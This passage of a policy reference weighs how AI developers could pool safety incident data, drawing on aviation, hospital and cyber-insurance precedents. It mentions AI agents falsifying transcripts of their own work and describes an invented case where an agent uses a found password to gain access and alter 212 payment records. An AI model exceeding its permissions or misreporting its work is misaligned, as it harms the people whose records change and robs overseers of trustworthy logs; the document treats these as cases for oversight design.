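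Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption for this kind of coordination. One argued that developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and that the government should regulate frontier AI directly. Only one was clearly open to an exemption for explicit coordination, as an alternative to guidance. The answers are short, and the collection is not a survey of the whole profession.

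Felstead suggests that Congress could instead require developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. Developers would then be stopping because the law required it, so they would not be conspiring with each other. Congress would still have to choose the threshold, decide who tests the models and deal with developers abroad. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon.

The arguments therefore support at most a temporary exemption for agreements to delay, with a public authority approving each agreement in advance and setting an end date. The case for sharing data does not depend on that exemption. Congress could pass the information clause without the delay clause, and each developer could still pause on its own in response to a shared warning.

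## How could an AI safety data pool be built?

AI developers could pool safety data through an independent body that sends urgent warnings within a day or two, publishes combined figures later and leaves every decision about a model to its developer. A contract could set most of the rules, but only a statute could keep the reports out of court or fully protect members from private antitrust suits. Recommendations below that name no source are this reference's own inferences.

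Organizations in aviation, hospital care and cyber insurance already collect sensitive safety data from people who have reasons to withhold it. Each field offers a model for an AI safety data pool, with different legal protection.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

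The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, then asked NASA to run a reporting system, because NASA does not investigate accidents or punish pilots. The FAA pays for the system. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

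According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. They merge reports of the same event into one record, remove anything that identifies the reporter and eventually destroy the original.

Pilots have a good reason to file. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it waives the fine or license suspension as long as:

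- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person filed the report within 10 days.

The system is much better at finding hazards than at measuring them. Fewer than 20 percent of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify them. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but those it warns often cooperate. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather.

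Safety data helps only if someone with authority studies it. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal reported that investigators found 15,214 earlier cases there of helicopters and commercial aircraft flying close together, about 13 a day over 39 months. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time.

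The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* faults the FAA for analyzing too little and acting too late. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* adds that the FAA mostly reviewed events one at a time to see whether someone had broken a rule, and that managers often discouraged reporting because reports made the facility look bad.

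### Patient safety organizations

Hospitals in the United States can report errors and near misses to patient safety organizations, which analyze them and suggest improvements. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes these reports privileged, so a patient who sues the hospital generally cannot obtain them. The privilege does not cover the patient's chart or other original records, and the hospital must still file any report that another law requires.

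In 2019, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that more than half of general hospitals worked with one of these organizations, and that nearly all of those hospitals considered it valuable. Their judgment of value does not measure how many injuries were prevented. The national database meant to combine the reports developed slowly, partly because the organizations did not all record events in the same format.

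### CyberAcuView

Seven large insurers, including AIG, Chubb and The Hartford, founded CyberAcuView in 2021 to pool their data on cyberattacks and claims. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the seven insurers own all of CyberAcuView and that it works under "strict antitrust review and guidance".

The insurance exemption already allowed cyber insurers to pool claims data, so antitrust law does not explain why they took until 2021 to do it. Trout and colleagues blame competition, since an insurer with good data on a new risk can profit by pricing coverage that its rivals cannot. An antitrust exemption alone may not persuade AI developers to share safety data either.

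CyberAcuView's clearest public product is an index of very large losses. According to Insurance Journal (2023), it covers cyber events that cost the industry more than $500 million and affect more than one insurer. CyberAcuView collects and combines the data, and approves the totals jointly with Perils, an independent catastrophe data company.

The public index leaves out smaller events, which are the ones most insurers see. The data may also be split between pools, since ISO runs a similar service for insurers that contribute to it, according to Verisk's *Cyber Data Exchange*. Hinton (2026), writing in *Cyber Insurance News Survey* in September, was still complaining of documented damage from AI "with no loss figures attached".

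### Who runs the pool?

Developers could run the pool themselves, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. They know the technology and already have a contract, but they would decide what their competitors and the public learn. A government agency would have more authority, but companies may withhold data from an agency that can punish them. A commercial operator would need to please its largest customers.

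*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes an information sharing center that would include five large developers, the main cloud companies and US national security agencies. This group may be suited to sharing information about threats from foreign spies, but it is less suited to ordinary incidents, because a developer might not want to report every embarrassing failure to agencies such as the FBI.

Insurers gave up control of ISO, and the FAA handed its reports to NASA. Both precedents support an independent nonprofit where staff make the decisions and most directors have no ties to developers. Requiring a written reply to every serious alert would also be sensible, given the Washington collision. Developers could decline to act on an alert but would have to confirm that they had read it.

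### What must developers report?

Developers can leave out whatever embarrasses them if reporting is entirely voluntary, but requiring them to report every odd output would make staff spend their time on trivia. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will share near misses that could hurt their reputation under any voluntary system. They want governments to require reports of severe incidents and to consider a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents.

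Insurers report under a statistical plan that specifies every field. A pool could similarly specify a short list of events that members must report, such as an agent getting around its permissions, whether or not the event caused harm. Members could also report anything else they thought useful. The pool would need to revise the list regularly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends mechanisms for updating reporting thresholds as the technology changes.

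Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a reporting form that suits this approach. In the initial report, the developer gives the facts it can reasonably have at that stage and marks dates and damage as known, estimated or unknown. It adds the cause in follow-up reports. The form does not cover how often the system was used, so a pool would have to add that to calculate rates.

The pool should accept reports from others as well as from developers. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Trout and colleagues would let individual employees of AI developers report to the voluntary database. Having hundreds of possible reporters instead of six companies would also make it harder to guess who had filed a report, although the details could still identify the company.

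### Who sees the raw records?

In insurance, the pool's staff see each company's records and regulators may see them, but competitors do not. The same rule would work for AI, but an engineer on loan from one developer should also not handle another developer's reports.

The pool must also decide how long to keep original reports. NASA destroys its originals, so nobody can steal or subpoena them, but this also prevents anyone from reexamining them. A report that staff file under "other" in 2027 might turn out to be an early case of an important problem. The pool could keep the technical record but store names separately and delete them once its questions are answered.

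Some outsiders need access too. FedScoop quotes the investigators of the Washington collision, who found that limited access to the data had made it harder for industry and government to identify the hazard. Independent researchers could look for patterns in AI records after staff have removed identifying details.

### What does the pool publish, and when?

A warning is most useful as soon as someone discovers the problem, but a combined figure protects contributors only if the pool waits until enough of them have submitted data.

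Example – How long to wait for five contributors

Suppose a pool has six members, each averaging one incident of a certain type per quarter. It publishes a quarterly total only if at least five members had such an incident. If incidents are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the pool could publish in about 29 percent of quarters. With yearly totals, it could publish in more than 99 percent of years.

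The pool should therefore keep warnings and statistics separate. It can send a warning immediately, because a warning describes a flaw and a fix and contains no totals. It can publish statistics once a year, or more often for common incidents. NASA allows up to five working days for screening, which would be too slow for a flaw that thousands of agents might encounter in an afternoon, so the pool would need staff on call.

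The public should get the statistics on the same day as members, because AI developers do not need the early access that ISO has given insurers.

### Who may join?

A pool that admits anyone may leak working attacks to criminals or hostile governments, but restricting membership can put small developers at a disadvantage, which was the concern in the Insurance Ireland case. *AI Integrity* names only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as developer members of its proposed center.

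The pool does not have to give everyone the same access:

| Material | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Combined statistics and general lessons | Anyone |
| Alerts with a flaw and a fix | Any developer that signs the contract and confirms its identity |
| Working attacks and detailed logs | Members that pass a security check |

The security check should measure how well a company protects the data, not how large it is. A ten-person company might pass by viewing the material on the pool's own computers instead of storing copies. The pool's staff should decide on applications, because existing members would be deciding whether to help a competitor. The staff should decide within a fixed time, give reasons and allow an appeal to someone outside the industry.

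ISO's fees are low enough for small insurers to afford. An AI pool could also keep its fees affordable by charging developers a small share of their revenue and letting the smallest ones join for free.

### Who audits the submissions?

NASA does not verify the reports it receives, which is acceptable for a system that mainly looks for hazards. A pool that publishes rates needs to verify its reports, as the AIG case showed. Insurance regulators compare statistical records with a company's accounts, but AI developers have no equivalent accounts for incidents.

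Auditors could use the developers' internal logs instead. If a developer has left out 5 percent of its reportable events, an auditor who checks 60 reportable events chosen at random from the logs has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one omission. The logs must be reliable for this to work, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts of their own work. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any unauthorized change is detectable.

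After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear power companies went further and formed an institute that inspects plants and pools incident data. Their insurer gives discounts for good results. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents, such as partial core melts, have since declined sharply. The inspectors include people from other power companies. Using inspectors from rival companies would be risky in AI, where the inspector's employer might be racing to build the same product, so independent auditors would be a better choice.

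The pool should not base its fees on the number of incidents a member reports. Its contract should also say that members owe their reports to the pool itself, which might give it the standing to sue that NCCI lacked.

### What may members do with the results?

The pool could let members use the results however they like, restrict that use to safety work, or require members to follow its recommendations. Binding recommendations might make everyone safer if they were right, but they would come close to an agreement on what to release and when.

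An AI pool's charter should let members ignore what the pool produces, as Thompson said ISO's charter does. The pool could explain how a failure happened and which fixes worked, but it should not recommend release dates or how long to hold back a model.

The contract should also ban members from advertising that they have fewer incidents than average, because such claims would give them another reason to underreport. It should ban them from agreeing to boycott companies that stay outside the pool.

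### An incident passes through the pool

The following incident is invented. A company uses an AI agent to compare invoices with its payment records, which the agent may read but not change. The agent finds an administrator's password in a log file, uses it to get more access and changes 212 payment records to fix what it takes to be errors. An accountant notices two days later. The cause is a widely used connector (software that links agents to other programs) that has been writing passwords to a log that agents can read.

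The developer files an initial report the next day. Nobody was hurt, so California's law would probably not require a report to the state. Staff phone the developer to confirm the cause, then sort the fields:

| Field | What the developer reported | What the pool does |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The agent used a password it found to change records | Sends at once |
| Suspected cause | Version 4.2 of the connector logs passwords | Sends at once |
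| Temporary fix | Turn off the log and change the passwords | Sends at once |
| Dates | Started on day 0, noticed on day 2, fixed on day 3 | Delays for the annual figures |
| Harm | 212 records changed, estimated cost $18,000 | Delays for the annual figures |
| Usage | 40,000 agent tasks that month | Delays, and publishes only as part of a total |
| Model and version | The developer's current model | Keeps for staff analysis |
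| Names | The developer and its customer | Removes from everything it sends, and deletes after follow-up |
| Commercial details | The customer's contract price and the date of the next product update | Removes on arrival |

The form does not ask for commercial details, but people in a hurry often include them. Staff should delete them before anyone else opens the report.

On day 4, the pool warns the connector's maker and then sends the alert to members. The alert does not mention invoices, because competitors might know which developer sells an invoice agent. Three weeks later, the developer confirms the cause in a follow-up report and adds that version 4.1 had the same flaw, so the pool corrects its alert.

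The pool publishes its annual figures the following spring. If eight developers reported 90 cases of agents exceeding their permissions in 30 million tasks, the published rate would be 3 per million. This incident is one of the 90, but nobody outside the pool can tell which developer it came from.

### An evaluation of an unreleased model

In another invented example, a developer tests whether an unreleased model can break into 50 simulated company networks. The model takes over 31 of them, while the developer's best public model took over 12.

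The score would reveal that a much stronger model is on its way, but competitors could learn how to run the test without it.

| Field | What the pool does |
|---|---|
| Instructions, permitted tools, number of attempts and scoring rule | Shares in its next monthly release |
| A fault in the test, such as an answer file that the model could open | Shares in its next monthly release |
| The 50 simulated networks | Shares only with members that pass the security check |
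| The scores of 31 and 12 | Never receives them before release. An independent evaluator holds them |
| The model's name, size and planned release date | Does not ask for them, and deletes them if they arrive |

A monthly release hides when each test arrived. If the pool sent out each test the day it came in, members might guess that someone had just finished training a model. The networks need more protection than the instructions because attackers could practice on the networks, and a developer could train a model on them, which would make the model's later scores meaningless.

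Other developers can then run the test on their own models to find out whether they have the same problem, without needing the first developer's score. Once that developer's model is public, the evaluator sends the pool its score, with the model version, test date and number of attempts.

The hard case is a result so alarming that waiting seems irresponsible. In a pool of six, members would learn a good deal even from a warning that said only that some model had crossed a danger line. The evaluator could instead warn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing, and the people who have to defend against the attack, such as the makers of the vulnerable software. If competitors also need to act, the warning should go to their safety staff and describe only the danger and the defense.

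### Candor, accountability and liability

The pilots' bargain does not transfer easily to companies. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly wants to avoid a fine or suspension, which the FAA can waive. A developer may worry more about lawsuits from customers, and no regulator can waive those. A confidentiality contract would not help much, because courts can still order the pool to hand over documents.

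But strong secrecy can also protect people who want to hide damaging information. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders do this to avoid lawsuits. If a developer could make a document secret just by sending it to the pool, it would have reason to send everything.

The hospital rule is a better compromise. Congress could protect the report a developer writes for the pool, but not the original logs, and require the developer to keep those logs. If an AI agent changed someone's payment records, that person could still obtain the logs and sue, but would have to make their case without the developer's analysis of its own mistakes.

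Protection should also be weaker when the harm is greater. NASA's system excludes accidents and crimes. An AI pool could similarly focus its protection on near misses and leave serious harm to public reporting laws. Confidentiality should not delay a warning to a victim, such as the Australian government after the breach of its health portal.

The pool could also limit how long reports stay secret. In 2025, the FAA proposed to withhold voluntary reports to two aviation safety programs from the public indefinitely, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Wants Some Aviation Safety Information Kept Under Wraps*. AI reports lose their commercial value much sooner. The pool could publish most of an incident's technical record after five years, except for attacks that still work.

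### Which rules need a statute?

Agreements can achieve quite a lot without new legislation. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railroads, which it says relies on agreements between the railroad regulator and individual railroads. But an agreement binds only those who sign it.

| Guardrail | Can a contract or charter supply it? |
|---|---|
| Members may ignore the pool's recommendations | Yes |
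| Limits on data fields, access to records and small totals | Yes |
| Fair admission and appeals | Yes, and competition law can back them up |
| Audits of members' logs | Yes, but the main penalties are damages and expulsion |
| Reports from developers that refuse to join | No, this needs a statute |
| Waivers of government fines | No, but a regulator can sometimes grant them under its existing powers, as the FAA does |
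| Protection of reports from subpoenas | No, this needs a statute |
| Exemption from public records laws for reports that an agency holds | No, unless an existing exemption applies |
| Full protection from private antitrust suits | No, this needs a statute. Notice under the research act can limit damages |

*AI Integrity* proposes that the Department of Homeland Security create a safe harbor for sharing information about attacks on AI models and declare that such information is not competitively sensitive. This might reassure some company lawyers, but the department does not enforce the antitrust laws.

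Developers could start with the data they can share under a contract alone. They could pool technical reports of past incidents, test methods and fixes, and leave scores from unreleased models with outside evaluators. If members then withheld reports of near misses because they feared subpoenas, Congress would have a specific problem to solve and some evidence of its size.
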